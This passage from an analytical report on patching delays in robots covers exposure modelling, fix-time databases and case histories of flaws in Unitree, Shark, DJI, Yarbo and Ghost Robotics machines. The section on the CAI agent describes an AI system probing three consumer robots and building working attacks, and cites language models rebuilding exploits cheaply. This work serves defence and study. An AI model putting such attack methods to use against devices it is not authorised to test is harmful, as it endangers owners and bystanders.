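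6 ÷ 200 = 0.03, or 3%

The group has 600 robots, as before, but it almost always misses the fault. Taking three robots from every warehouse would also give 600, and would always include some from the cold store. If the maker picks six heated warehouses close to its office, the group has no chance of finding the fault. Most real faults fall somewhere between these extremes, so a maker should spread its test group over different climates, hardware revisions and tasks, even if that makes the trial harder to supervise.

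A longer trial catches faults that take time to appear, but it leaves the rest of the fleet unpatched for longer. For a security flaw that attackers are already using, a short trial on a varied group is probably the better choice. The trial also has to cover data files, such as the rules in CrowdStrike's faulty update.

A factory with six robots can't rely on its own tests to catch rare faults in an update. Testing on all six gives it a 3% chance of seeing a fault that affects one robot in 200. The factory therefore depends on the maker's trials and on other customers reporting problems, which is harder to organise when updates are delivered by USB stick and the robots don't send back data.

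### Keeping attackers away from an unpatched robot

An owner who can't install a patch yet can try to keep attackers from reaching the flaw. For CVE-2026-8153, Universal Robots recommends putting the robot behind a firewall and separating it from the office network. It also recommends turning off the Dashboard Server if the owner doesn't use it, or otherwise allowing only trusted computers to connect.

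These measures take effect quickly and don't change the robot's software, but they can still stop production, for instance if a PLC uses the Dashboard Server to start the robot's programs. CISA therefore advises an impact analysis before taking defensive measures too.

Turning off the service may not work on the robots that need it most. In the releases covered by the March safety notice, a service could keep running after its switch showed "disabled". The notice doesn't name the Dashboard Server, so that service may not be affected. Universal Robots says the firewall worked correctly, but the screen could show open ports as closed. An owner of an unpatched robot should check from another computer that the port is closed.

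A firewall also doesn't help against an attacker who already controls a trusted computer. If the robot accepts commands only from the line's PLC, an attacker who breaks into the PLC can send it commands. A technician's infected laptop can also carry an attack past the firewall. CISA warns that virtual private networks, which provide encrypted remote access, can have vulnerabilities and are only as secure as the devices connected to them. Firewalls and VPNs therefore need patching too.

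Some robots have relied on isolation from the start. Universal Robots said in a 2022 statement, quoted in NVD's *CVE-2020-10265*, that its older CB2 and CB3 models were designed for factory networks whose security depends on firewalls at the boundary. Sometimes no patch is available. The Hacker News' *Critical CODESYS Flaw Lets Hackers Take Over Industrial Controllers Without a Password* (2026) reports a flaw in 26 industrial control products, with fixes available for 13. Owners of the other 13 can restrict access while they wait.

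Isolation is worthwhile even for a patched robot because it gives some protection against flaws that nobody has published yet. When it substitutes for a patch, it has to hold until the patch arrives, and it can fail if someone opens a port for remote support and forgets to close it.

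## How long flaws stay open in fielded robots

An owner who relies on a firewall in place of a patch needs to know how long the flaw will stay open. The maker first has to write and release a fix, which can take from days to years after someone discovers the flaw. The owner then has to install it, and many owners postpone that.

Both parts belong to the *window of exposure*, the time from when an attacker could first exploit a flaw to when a particular robot has the fix installed. The window often opens the day the robot ships, because the flaw is already there. But nobody can date attacks that use a flaw only the attacker knows about, so most figures start when somebody reports or publishes it.

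### A model of exposure

One way to add up the risk is to count *robot-days*. One robot running with a known flaw for one day is one robot-day. Suppose the maker of a fleet of N robots releases a fix D days after the discovery of a flaw. After that, half of the robots that still lack the fix install it every h days, so h is the *half-life* of the installation. The number of robots still unpatched t days after the release is

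N × 2^(−t/h)

With 10,000 robots and a half-life of 60 days, 5,000 are unpatched after 60 days, 2,500 after 120 and 1,250 after 180. Adding up every day after the release gives N × h/ln 2, where ln 2 is about 0.693. Before the release, all N robots were exposed for D days, so the total is

N × (D + h/ln 2)

If the fix takes 30 days, this comes to

10,000 × (30 + 60/0.693) ≈ 10,000 × 116.6 ≈ 1.17 million robot-days

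About three quarters of this exposure comes after the maker has released the fix.

The formula assumes that every owner installs the fix sooner or later. Suppose instead that 20% never do, perhaps because the integrator has gone out of business or nobody remembers that the robot is on the network. Over the five years after the discovery, the exposure is

robots that update: 8,000 × 116.6 ≈ 0.93 million

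robots that never update: 2,000 × 1,825 = 3.65 million

total: about 4.6 million robot-days

The fifth of the fleet that never updates accounts for about 80% of the total. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the total.

| Assumption | Robot-days over five years |
|---|---|
| Fix after 30 days, half-life of 60 days, 20% never update | 4.58 million |
| Fix after 15 days | 4.46 million |
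| Half-life of 30 days | 4.24 million |
| Only 10% never update | 2.87 million |
| Fix after 1,500 days | 16.3 million |

A maker that already fixes flaws within a month gains little by working faster, and would do better to find the owners who never update. A maker that takes four years mainly needs to produce fixes sooner.

Real updates are less smooth than the model assumes, since a factory may update all its robots in one maintenance shift. The model also treats a robot behind a good firewall the same as one on an open network, though the first is in less danger, and it assumes that the fix works. Still, it uses three numbers that an owner or regulator would want from a maker: the time to a fix, the half-life, and the share of robots that never update. Published evidence on robots covers only the time to a fix, and that coverage is limited.

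### The Robot Vulnerability Database

Much of the published evidence on fix times goes back to one company, Alias Robotics, a Spanish firm that sells security for robots, and to the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD), which it created and sponsors. In *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)*, Mayoral Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues (2019) argued that robots needed their own catalogue. A search for "robot" in the general CVE list returned only 43 entries, and many entries on robot software omitted details needed to reproduce the flaw, such as the version of the robot.

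The database is public and runs on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Anyone with an account can submit a flaw. Maintainers review it and give it a severity score that weighs physical danger more heavily than the usual scoring system does. Ideally, an entry also links to a ready-made software environment for reproducing the flaw. Alias Robotics' *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* announced a 90-day deadline for new flaws. If a maker hasn't fixed a flaw by then, the finder can publish it, which puts pressure on the maker.

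At the end of 2019 the database held 110 vulnerabilities, 61 of them in ABB products. ABB has a broad range of products and had attracted more attention from researchers than smaller makers, so the count doesn't show that its robots were the least secure. Mayoral Vilches and colleagues noted that several of the ABB entries concerned industrial control equipment and needed a closer look. They also acknowledged other biases. Researchers mostly publish severe flaws, makers may keep minor ones to themselves, and flaws without a severity score can get the highest one by default.

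In one of the ABB entries, the company's "mitigation" was a warning to users about the risks, with no change to the software. Anyone who measures fix times by counting the days until mitigation could record such a warning as a repair.

### ABB's 1,500 days

*Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), a doctoral thesis by an Alias Robotics researcher, compares three robot makers using the RVD. ABB's fastest fix came 14 days after disclosure, but its average was about 1,500 days, or more than four years. Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR) and Universal Robots had flaws that were still open after more than a year.

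The thesis is from 2025, but its figures describe the three makers as they were several years ago. Mayoral-Vilches adapted the charts from an earlier article of his, and the surveys he presents beside them date from 2019 to 2021. One MiR flaw in the database let anyone on the robot's network download its maps, because the access codes came from a published default password. Alias Robotics published the flaw on June 24, 2020, according to GCVE (2020). If it was among the flaws open for more than a year, Mayoral-Vilches counted the flaws in the second half of 2021 at the earliest.

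The thesis doesn't give the number of flaws in the ABB average, but a few very old cases probably don't explain the 1,500-day figure. If ABB had fixed half of its flaws in 60 days, the other half would have had to stay open for an average of 2,940 days, or about eight years. Unless the sample was tiny, a good many flaws must have stayed open for years.

An average fix time normally includes only flaws that somebody has fixed, so it can't show that ABB was slower than the other two. If maker A fixes all ten of its flaws after 1,000 days each, while maker B fixes two after 20 days and ignores the other eight, B has a much lower average even though it still has eight open flaws after five years and A has none. A fairer comparison would give the share of flaws still open after one year, two years and so on. Mayoral-Vilches reads the spread of ABB's fix dates as a sign of more security work than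 at MiR or Universal Robots, where the charts showed flaws that nobody had dealt with.

He also compared public records of flaws with private ones. For ABB, four out of five known flaws were public, while for MiR and Universal Robots four out of five were still private. He treats this ratio as a measure of how seriously a maker takes security. But it also depends on Alias Robotics, which chose which robots to test and had not yet published some of its own findings.

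That company finds robot flaws, records them in a database it sponsors, can assign them official CVE numbers, and sells software to protect the same robots, so it has a financial reason to look for neglect. Its measurements may still be right, and few others have published any, but nobody appears to have independently repeated its analysis of fix times.

### Flaws from 2017 that were still there in 2019

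The best-documented case of old flaws in robots involves arms made by Universal Robots. In 2017, Cerrudo and Apa of the security company IOActive reported several flaws in the arms. The controller had a publicly known built-in password, and it ran commands in the robot's programming language from anyone who sent them over the network. An attacker could also take control by sending an overlong message that overwrote memory.

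Universal Robots representatives said in 2018 that the company had applied security patches, according to *Industrial robot ransomware* (Mayoral-Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues, 2019). The researchers, all from Alias Robotics, could find no public information about those patches. They tested a UR3, one of Universal Robots' smaller arms, and confirmed that several of the old flaws were still there.

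To show what an attacker could do with these flaws, the team wrote *ransomware*, a program that locks a machine until the owner pays. It could infect the robot over its network, using the known password or the memory flaw, or from a USB stick plugged into the teach pendant, using a newer flaw. It then changed the password, disabled the default safety configuration, encrypted the owner's programs and covered the screen with a message. The team demonstrated it at a robotics conference in December 2019 but did not release the code.

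The test involved a single robot, and the paper doesn't name the software release it was running. If a patch existed but this robot lacked it, the test would be evidence about installation, not about how long the maker took to issue a fix. The absence of any public notice makes it less likely that a patch existed, but an owner in 2019 would have had trouble telling whether the maker had issued no patch or the robot simply hadn't received it.

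The company and the team also disagreed about what counted as a flaw. Company representatives told the team that the robot was "designed to be open". Integrators do need to send an arm commands from other machines, so the maker could see the missing check as a feature and leave the flaw open indefinitely. The built-in password is harder to defend as a feature.

Mayoral-Vilches's *Robot Hacking Manual (RHM)* (2022) claims that the flaws from 2017 still affected most robots from Universal Robots as of 2021. It gives no count and comes from the same researcher as the 2019 test, so it adds little to that test. The company has since changed its approach at least in part, as its advisory on CVE-2026-8153 shows.

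### Half of the robot records have a confirmed fix

A newer and larger public database covers more of the industry, listing known flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. The Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened it on December 2, 2026. *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), an article on the British news site Modern Robotics & A.I., summarises the group's first analysis, which used data up to November 16.

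The analysis covered 1,134 records, 255 of them specific to robots. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of the robot flaws (49.8%), compared with 90% for AI software. An attacker could exploit 167 of the robot flaws over a network, without a login or any action by the user. The group judged that 81 could have serious physical effects, but did not present this as a record of attacks.

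The other 128 robot flaws may or may not have a fix. If makers had quietly fixed a quarter of them, the true share with a fix would be

(127 + 32) ÷ 255 ≈ 62%

Differences in record-keeping may also explain part of the gap between robots and AI software. Much AI software is open source, so anyone can look up the change that repaired a flaw. A robot maker can release a fix under the words "Security fixes", as Universal Robots did in March 2026, and leave outsiders to guess which flaws it covers. Even so, a gap of 40 percentage points is large, and a fix that owners can't identify is of limited use to them. But the figures don't show how much of the gap comes from missing fixes and how much from poor documentation.

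Even a recent, prominent case can be hard to classify. In August 2026, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) described the fixed firmware versions for two flaws in the G1 humanoid as unverified. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Unitree released new firmware on September 1 that reportedly blocks the attack, but the researcher who found the flaws had not tested it. Whether this counts as a confirmed fix depends on the database editors' rule, which the news summary doesn't include.

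The database also has a commercial partner, the security firm VicOne, which helped build it and sells robot makers tools and services for finding weaknesses in their software. The Robot Report noted that VicOne also ran a hacking exercise at the group's DEF CON event. A low share of fixed flaws helps VicOne sell these services, but the database is open, so outsiders can at least check individual records.

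### How many robots have the fix

Most of a fleet may still lack a fix that is already available. No published study appears to have measured which software versions are installed across a fleet of robots in everyday use, or how quickly the robots moved to a fixed version. The 60-day half-life and the 20% of robots that never update are therefore assumptions, and nobody outside the makers can say whether they are close to the true figures.

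The available evidence is mostly expert judgement. In his thesis, Mayoral-Vilches rates patching as "often" done in office computing, "rare" in industrial control systems and "very rare" in robotics, and he blames complex setups for its rarity in robotics. In his 2019 survey of people who use the Robot Operating System (ROS), 73% said they had not invested enough in protecting their robots, and only 26% had invested at all. The 52 respondents chose to take part, and the survey didn't cover how long they took to install updates.

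Research on other connected devices comes closer to showing how long flaws stay open. Ebbers studied the firmware age of 1.06 million such devices, but the work is older and the devices were not a sample of robots, so it is only indirect evidence. Robots may lag further behind because they are harder to restart than office devices. But a factory that pays for a maintenance contract may update its robots more reliably than a household updates its camera. Firmware age is also an imperfect measure of danger, because two-year-old firmware is fine if nobody has found a flaw in it since.

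In an internet scan, researchers send a short message to many public internet addresses and record which computers answer in a way typical of a certain program. Mayoral-Vilches's thesis describes a scan for RTPS, the protocol that carries messages between programs in ROS 2. Such a scan can find robots that strangers can reach, but it can also pick up a simulator on a student's laptop, and it misses every robot behind a firewall. Unless the answer includes a version number, the researchers can't tell whether a robot has a given fix.

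Counts from a maker's own servers have the same limit. A researcher who watched part of the cloud service for Shark robot vacuums for 24 hours saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. About 674,000 of those vacuums sent a reply linked to the function he had used to take control of a second vacuum he owned. These counts show how many robots one flaw might reach, but not which software the robots ran.

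The installed version didn't matter for that flaw, because SharkNinja, the maker, fixed it on its servers in July 2026 and owners had nothing to install. In the model, a server fix has a half-life of practically zero, and even the robots of the most careless owners benefit. Some flaws can't be fixed this way. A flaw in the robot's own Bluetooth software, for example, stays until the robot gets new firmware. But where a maker has the choice, moving a check from the robot to the server avoids the slowest part of the process.

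Makers whose robots connect to a cloud service probably already have the missing data. They could publish the share of robots on the fixed version 30, 90 and 365 days after each security release. The calculation should include robots that have stopped reporting. If a maker has sold 10,000 robots, 7,000 still connect, and 6,300 of those have the fix, the maker could advertise 90% but can confirm the fix on only 63% of the robots it sold. Some of the 3,000 that no longer connect may have been scrapped, and some may be working offline with the old software.

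### An AI agent and three consumer robots

AI could change these figures by making flaws much easier to find. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) tested this on three consumer robots with CAI, an open-source AI agent from Alias Robotics. Starting with only each product's name, the agent looked for network and wireless connections, tested them for weaknesses and tried to build working attacks. Human operators guided it and stepped in when a test reached a maker's cloud servers.

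| Robot | Flaws found | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hookii Neomow, a lawnmower | 9 | A service meant for developers gave full control without a password; every robot used the same login for the maker's message server |
| Hypershell X, a powered exoskeleton for walking | 12 | Anyone in Bluetooth range could connect and send commands; updates had a CRC checksum but no signature |
| HOBOT S7 Pro, a window cleaner | 17 | It obeyed movement commands without a login; it accepted firmware data without checking a signature |

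The team rated 30 of the 38 flaws high or critical. Two of the three robots did not check signatures on their updates, so the update systems that should deliver the fixes also need fixing. With the shared Hookii login and the server's default administrator password, the team could see 267 connected lawnmowers and confirmed that it could send them commands.

The work took about seven hours in total, compared with an estimated 33 hours for human experts. The comparison is rough because the team describes its timings as approximate, not as controlled measurements. An independent human team examined the exoskeleton and got similar results in about five hours, less than half the 11 hours per robot that the estimate implies. The paper's abstract mentions "months of specialized security research", which is hard to reconcile with 33 hours, even if several specialists share the work.

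Skilled operators guided the agent, so the experiment can't show that a beginner would have found the same flaws. Two of the exoskeleton flaws came from reading the program code and have no working attack to confirm them, and one finding on the window cleaner's cloud platform appeared only once. Most of the others were elementary mistakes, such as a missing password, which a competent tester would look for first, so a well-protected robot would be a harder test.

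Five of the eight authors work for Alias Robotics, and the paper argues for new AI-based defences that build on the company's Robot Immune System. A European Union grant for that product partly funded the research. Another author works for IOActive, which sells security services. A contributor to the study writes in an essay published by IOActive (2026) that the barrier of specialised knowledge "no longer exists", but evidence from three robots cannot establish that.

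The general claim has some support from outside this group. In February 2026 the engineer Sammy Azdoufal was using AI to build a remote control for his DJI robot vacuum when he discovered, without looking for flaws, that he could reach about 6,700 vacuums around the world, according to SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums*.

Faster discovery helps owners only if makers keep up. If the maker of the window cleaner could fix one flaw a month, it would need 17 months to fix all 17, and the average flaw would wait nine months. The real work may be smaller, because several of the flaws share a cause, and a proper login for Bluetooth connections could remove many of them at once. But a maker has to accept the report first. The team tried to contact all three companies, and Hypershell replied that it was not taking vulnerability reports. When a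 maker refuses reports, D has no upper limit in the model.

The team also decided not to request CVE numbers for the 38 flaws, because it believes that the CVE system does little to get products fixed. Databases built from CVE records may therefore not include these flaws. If other researchers do the same, published figures for the share of robot flaws that have a fix will become less reliable.

### From disclosure to attack

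Slow installation matters more when attackers soon have a working method, or *exploit*. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) cites an analysis of 3,549 published flaws, each paired with an exploit. The median time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to 68 days in 2021, 5.3 days in 2023 and zero in 2025. The share of exploits that appeared on or before the day of disclosure rose from 19% to 54%.

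These medians can be applied to the model fleet of 10,000 robots, with a half-life of 60 days and every robot updating eventually. If the maker releases the fix on the day it discloses the flaw, this many robots are still unpatched when the typical exploit appears:

| Year | Median time to an exploit | Robots still unpatched |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 771 days | About 1 |
| 2021 | 68 days | About 4,600 |
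| 2023 | 5.3 days | About 9,400 |
| 2025 | 0 days | 10,000 |

With the 2018 median, nearly all owners who updated slowly were protected before the typical exploit appeared, but with the 2025 median, none of them are. If a fifth of owners never update, at least 2,000 robots are unpatched in every row.

The real trend is probably less steep. The analysis includes only flaws that have an exploit, and most published flaws may never get one. Exploits also seem to appear faster in recent years than they really do, because one that takes two years to appear can't yet be in the data for a flaw from 2025. This affects the last figure most and barely affects the fall from 771 to 68 days. The analysis also covers software of all kinds, and an attacker who can choose between a popular web server and a rare robot will usually pick the web server.

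This analysis measures time from disclosure, which can come weeks after the patch, as it did with CVE-2026-8153. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly attackers work backwards from a robot patch to an exploit.

Reported attacks on robots have been uncommon. In the 2019 ROS survey, 9% of respondents, about five people, had seen a cyberattack. Two months after the fix for CVE-2026-8153, CISA had no reports of public attacks using the flaw. These numbers may be low partly because some robots keep no useful logs.

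AI also makes it cheaper to turn a published flaw into an exploit. In *Certifying Ghosts*, Mayoral-Vilches cites a 2024 experiment in which an agent based on GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 published flaws when given their official descriptions, but only 7% without them. The difference shows how much an advisory can help an attacker, though GPT-4 is now an old model. The study of the three consumer robots cites later work in which language models rebuilt exploits for published flaws at an average cost of $2.77 each.

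Makers can use the same tools to find and repair flaws sooner. According to Mayoral-Vilches, AI defenders in controlled contests have patched flaws faster than AI attackers could exploit them, though that result also comes from Alias Robotics. Faster repair could shorten D from months to days, but it would change h much less in a factory where a technician still has to carry a USB stick to each arm and test the emergency stop afterwards.

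## What happened when robot flaws were reported in 2025 and 2026

Researchers publicised robot flaws in 2025 and 2026, some in the makers' servers and some in the robots' own software. Several involved both, which makes it hard to say when the affected robots were safe again. Four of the cases concern Unitree, ranging from a cloud service that the company shut down within days to a Bluetooth flaw that still had no confirmed fix a year after publication.

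### The Go1's remote-access service

The Go1 is a four-legged robot that Unitree released in 2021 and discontinued about two years later. Each time the robot started, one of its onboard computers launched a program called CloudSail. The program opened a *tunnel*, a connection that let someone elsewhere on the internet reach the robot and the network around it, even behind a firewall. According to AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), Unitree had not documented the service, and anyone with a valid access key could take complete control of the robot.

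Unitree received its first warning about a suspected backdoor on Twitter in December 2023. Andreas Makris, who later found the flaw in Unitree's update packages, and Kevin Finisterre published details of the backdoor on March 21, 2025, and emailed the company the next day. Unitree invalidated the key on March 23, two days after publication and almost 16 months after the first warning.

Unitree said it changed the key on March 24 and shut down the whole tunnel service on March 29, according to TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*. It blamed hackers for illegally obtaining the key, which it said an outside cloud provider stored. It also rejected the word "backdoor", arguing that any owner could log in to the robot and see the program's files. The researchers had tested the flaw on each other's robots, and Makris said they could not tell whether Unitree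 had built a backdoor on purpose or just programmed carelessly, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025).

Cancelling the key protected every Go1 at once, including those whose owners didn't know about the problem. But CloudSail stayed on the robots, and a new key would reopen the tunnel. AHA! therefore advises concerned owners to disable it, which requires logging in to the robot and typing commands. Makris and Finisterre report in *Unitree Robot BLE Service Command Injection Analysis* (2025) that Unitree later said it had also put a patch on its download page in April 2025. No published test of that patch has turned up.

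### The Bluetooth flaw of September 2025

Owners of Unitree's newer robots can connect them to Wi-Fi from a phone over Bluetooth. Every Go2, B2, G1 and H1 used the same built-in encryption key for this, and the login was a single fixed word. The robots also passed the Wi-Fi name and password to their operating system without checking them for hidden commands. Together, these flaws let anyone in Bluetooth range take full control of a robot.

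All of this was in the firmware, so Unitree couldn't fix it from a server. A proper login would have blocked the attack, but according to AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), any logged-in user could still have gained full control until Unitree also repaired the Wi-Fi setup.

Makris discovered the flaw on April 14, 2025, and the researchers contacted Unitree a month later. They wrote to sales, marketing and human-resources addresses, and Unitree took two weeks to create an address for security reports. Finisterre asked for an in-person demonstration or the loan of a robot, and Unitree refused both. On July 20 the company wrote that fixes would need a redesign "taking quarters or years", and after July 25 the researchers heard nothing more. They had already published the shared key in July, and they published the complete attack on September 20.

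They write in their summary that Unitree gave no acknowledgment or timeline, but the dated log below it includes a partial acknowledgment and the estimate of quarters or years. The log has no entry for handing over the technical details, so it is unclear how much Unitree knew before publication.

On September 29, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). Eight days later, AHA! confirmed that recent updates did not fix the flaw. Unitree also stressed that its robots work offline by default, according to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025). Working offline gives little protection when someone nearby can send the robot commands over Bluetooth.

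There is little later evidence about whether Unitree fixed the flaw. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-39519 · Unitree · Unitree B2+3* (2025), a database record last updated in February 2026, still had no information about a fixed version. Humanoid.guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* (2026) relays a Tech Times report that independent researchers had not documented a public patch by September 2026. Neither source describes a new test, so Unitree may have fixed the flaw without anyone recording it.

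Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that he recommended owners switch off Bluetooth and keep the robot on a separate Wi-Fi network. He considered both measures short-term protection and added, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real."

The researchers also called the flaw "wormable", meaning that an infected robot could find others nearby and infect them. That follows from the design, since the robots have Bluetooth radios and all used the same key. But the published analysis doesn't describe a test in which one robot infected another.

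### The Go2 flaws of February 2026

Olivier Laflamme and a colleague bought a Go2 in October 2025. They used a recovery tool from a community of Unitree owners to install release 1.1.7, because the Bluetooth flaw let them log in to that release. An attacker with physical access to the robot could presumably do the same, which would be a downgrade attack.

Within two days they found a way for another computer on the network to make the robot run a program, as Laflamme (2026) describes in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*. Unitree answered their first message a day later and asked them to try the newer release 1.1.11. The attack failed on that release because the robot no longer offered the message channel the attack used. But the release had not fixed the faulty code, and the researchers reached it the same day by altering an action stored in the robot's phone app.

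Unitree reproduced both attacks by November 18 and opened an official disclosure programme the next day. In the meantime, the researchers' report had leaked. They had given Unitree a private link to it, and somebody passed the link on to a researcher at a Chinese security lab, who posted it on X. That researcher later removed the post, and Laflamme believes posting it was an honest mistake. Anyone who copied the report had instructions for attacking robots that Unitree had not yet patched.

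On February 24, 2026, Unitree released version 1.1.13 over the air to fix the phone-app flaw, 113 days after the researchers submitted their evidence. Unitree had told them in December that it had sent out a fix, but they did not test that fix, and Laflamme reports no test of 1.1.13 either.

The network flaw will probably stay open in the EDU version, which Unitree sells for research and programming. Laflamme attributes this to the deeper access that version gives customers. Universal Robots gave a similar reason for leaving its arms open to commands from other machines. Without an update, EDU owners have to control who can join the robot's network.

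### The G1 flaws of August 2026

At a hacker congress in late 2025, Shipei Qu and two colleagues presented more flaws in Unitree's robots. According to the schedule published by CCC, the German association behind the event, they could use a flaw in a cloud service to take over any G1 connected to the internet. The schedule doesn't mention whether Unitree had fixed the flaw.

Laflamme then spent about three months on the G1 EDU humanoid and combined faults in Unitree's cloud with faults in the robot. The robot gave anyone nearby an encrypted copy of its Bluetooth key, which only Unitree's server could decrypt. But the server decrypted it for any logged-in user without checking that the user owned the robot. With the key, an attacker could log in over Bluetooth and exploit a memory error to gain full control, according to *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026).

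The attack depended on every one of these faults, so fixing any one was enough to stop it. Unitree started with the easiest fix, adding the ownership check to its server in July, about two months after Laflamme's report. Owners did not have to do anything. When Laflamme published his findings on August 27, he said the new check stopped his demonstration.

The faults in the robot remained. The Hacker News notes that the attack could still work for someone whose account was linked to the robot or who already had its key. The server check in July would not have invalidated any keys an attacker collected in June. None of the reports mentions Unitree replacing the keys.

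Firmware 1.5.5.0, the September release that Laflamme had not tested, reportedly blocks the whole attack. It is unclear whether it also repairs a separate flaw in the robot's chat service, which an attacker could use over a network cable. An owner would also have trouble finding out which version to install. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* lists firmware up to 1.5.2 as affected but gives no fixed version. HOL (2026), a site that tracks such records, lists the fixed version as "Not reported", based on a source record last changed a week after 1.5.5.0 came out.

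Unitree had probably changed the G1 EDU's Bluetooth key system, which was part of the 2025 flaw, by the time of Laflamme's tests. If the whole fleet still shared one key, an attacker wouldn't need to ask Unitree's server for a particular robot's key. This inference doesn't show that the original attack fails, or that the other three models received the same change.

This time, a test did cover spread from robot to robot. With two G1s in one room, a compromised G1 could take over the other. The test can't show how far an infection would spread through a warehouse, where robots move in and out of range and may run different firmware. The server check has since stopped that version of the attack.

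### Two vacuum makers repair their servers

The Shark vacuum flaw, which SharkNinja fixed on its servers, came from a rule about which machines a vacuum could communicate with. Each vacuum proves its identity to the cloud with a digital certificate. The cloud checked the certificate but did not restrict it to the vacuum it belonged to. In simplified form, the repair changes one line:

before: vacuum 17 may exchange messages with every vacuum

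after: vacuum 17 may exchange messages only about itself

Edwin Shuttleworth of the security company Finite State calls this a confusion of authentication and authorisation, according to Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*. Authentication establishes who is asking, and authorisation determines what they may do. Giving every vacuum its own certificate provides only authentication.

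Such a repair can take months even when it is technically simple. The researcher, who uses the name tokay0, reported the flaw on March 1, 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shark robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*. SharkNinja acknowledged the report that month but had not fixed the flaw when tokay0 published it on July 13, according to CyberInsider's *Millions of Shark robot vacuums vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026). Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) reports that it was still unfixed on July 17. SharkNinja fixed it on July 20, 141 days after the report and seven days after publication.

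SharkNinja then announced that it had "completely addressed" the vulnerability, according to Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026). The flaw had exposed Wi-Fi passwords, and a server repair doesn't protect any data already stolen. There is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw, but a cautious owner might still change their Wi-Fi password.

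DJI acted faster to fix a flaw that accidentally gave Sammy Azdoufal access to thousands of other people's Romo vacuums. Its servers accepted his vacuum's login token as if he owned them all. DJI claims to have discovered the problem itself in late January 2026, according to Particle.news' *DJI Vacuum Vulnerability Gave One Researcher Access to 7,000 Home Robots Worldwide*. AI CERTs, a training company, dates the two server patches to February 8 and 10. If these dates are right, the repair took about two weeks and owners had little or nothing to install.

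It did not fix everything. SlashGear reports that some concerns remained, including a way to watch a vacuum's video without its security PIN.

Owners have to do much more when the repair is made on the device. CISA's *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)* covers robot vacuums that used a built-in key and downloaded software without checking its integrity. It lists seven models or series with five different minimum versions, so an owner has to identify the exact model and compare version numbers. G1 owners still had no such number to compare when Laflamme published his findings.

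### Yarbo: updates that restored the old password

Makris found that thousands of Yarbo's robotic lawnmowers shared the same administrator password. He could read owners' email addresses, Wi-Fi passwords and GPS positions, and he plotted more than 11,000 devices on a map. In a test for The Verge, he took control of a 200-pound mower in New York State from Germany, according to TechRadar's *Attack of the AI lawnmowers?*.

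An owner could change the password, but firmware updates reportedly changed it back. This can happen when an update replaces the whole system, including the file that stores the password. An owner who changed the password and then installed an update would have been exposed again, probably without noticing. A maker can catch this before release by changing the password on a test mower, installing the update and trying the original password.

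Makris published his findings before Yarbo had finished its repairs. The company then said it had switched off its remote diagnostic tunnels, reset the passwords and moved to separate credentials for each device. It kept remote access to customers' mowers but promised to limit who could use it and to log each use. Neither Makris nor The Verge's reporter was convinced.

Remote access lets a maker examine a faulty mower without sending a technician, which many owners would appreciate. But every mower has it, even those that never need help, and owners have no simple way to see who is using it. If owners had to switch it on for each repair, a stolen support login would reach far fewer mowers.

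### No reported fix for the Vision 60

The Vision 60 is a four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics that armed forces and security teams use. On July 27, 2026, Spain's cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, published an advisory, *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60*, that describes three flaws. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could steer it, watch its cameras or trigger its emergency stop without a login. Someone with a modified app could join an operator's session unnoticed, and an attacker on the local network could cut off the operator and keep them from regaining control.

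INCIBE lists version 5.5.0 of the robot's phone app as affected, but updating the app alone is unlikely to fix the flaw. An attacker can use an altered app that skips any new check, so the robot itself must require the login.

The advisory reported no solution, and Modern Robotics & A.I. was still quoting that statement on December 4, more than four months later. No later notice of a fix has turned up. Ghost Robotics could have sent a fix privately to its military customers, in which case outsiders might never hear of it. Until owners receive a fix, their main protection is keeping strangers off the robot's Wi-Fi.

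### Which repairs have outsiders confirmed?

| Case | Time from report to repair | Where the repair was made | What owners had to do | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go1 tunnel | Two days after publication | Cloud | Nothing, or disable CloudSail to be safe | AHA! records the known key as revoked |
| Bluetooth flaw of 2025 | Unknown | Robot | Switch off Bluetooth and wait | AHA! found it still open in October 2025 |
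| Go2 phone-app flaw | 113 days | Robot | Install 1.1.13 | Unitree's word |
| G1 Bluetooth attack | About two months for the cloud, longer for the robot | Cloud and robot | Install 1.5.5.0 | Laflamme says the cloud fix stops his attack; he had not tested the firmware |
| Shark | 141 days | Cloud | Nothing | The researcher records it as patched |
| DJI Romo | About two weeks, by DJI's account | Cloud | Little or nothing | DJI's word; other problems remained |
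| Yarbo | Unknown | Cloud and robot | Not clear | Yarbo's word, which Makris doubts |
| Vision 60 | None reported | Robot, most likely | Restrict Wi-Fi access | Nothing to test |

In these cases, evidence from outside the companies supports only cloud repairs, most clearly the G1's server check. No outsider has confirmed that a firmware repair worked. The one documented outside check of firmware, by AHA! in October 2025, found that the flaw was still there.

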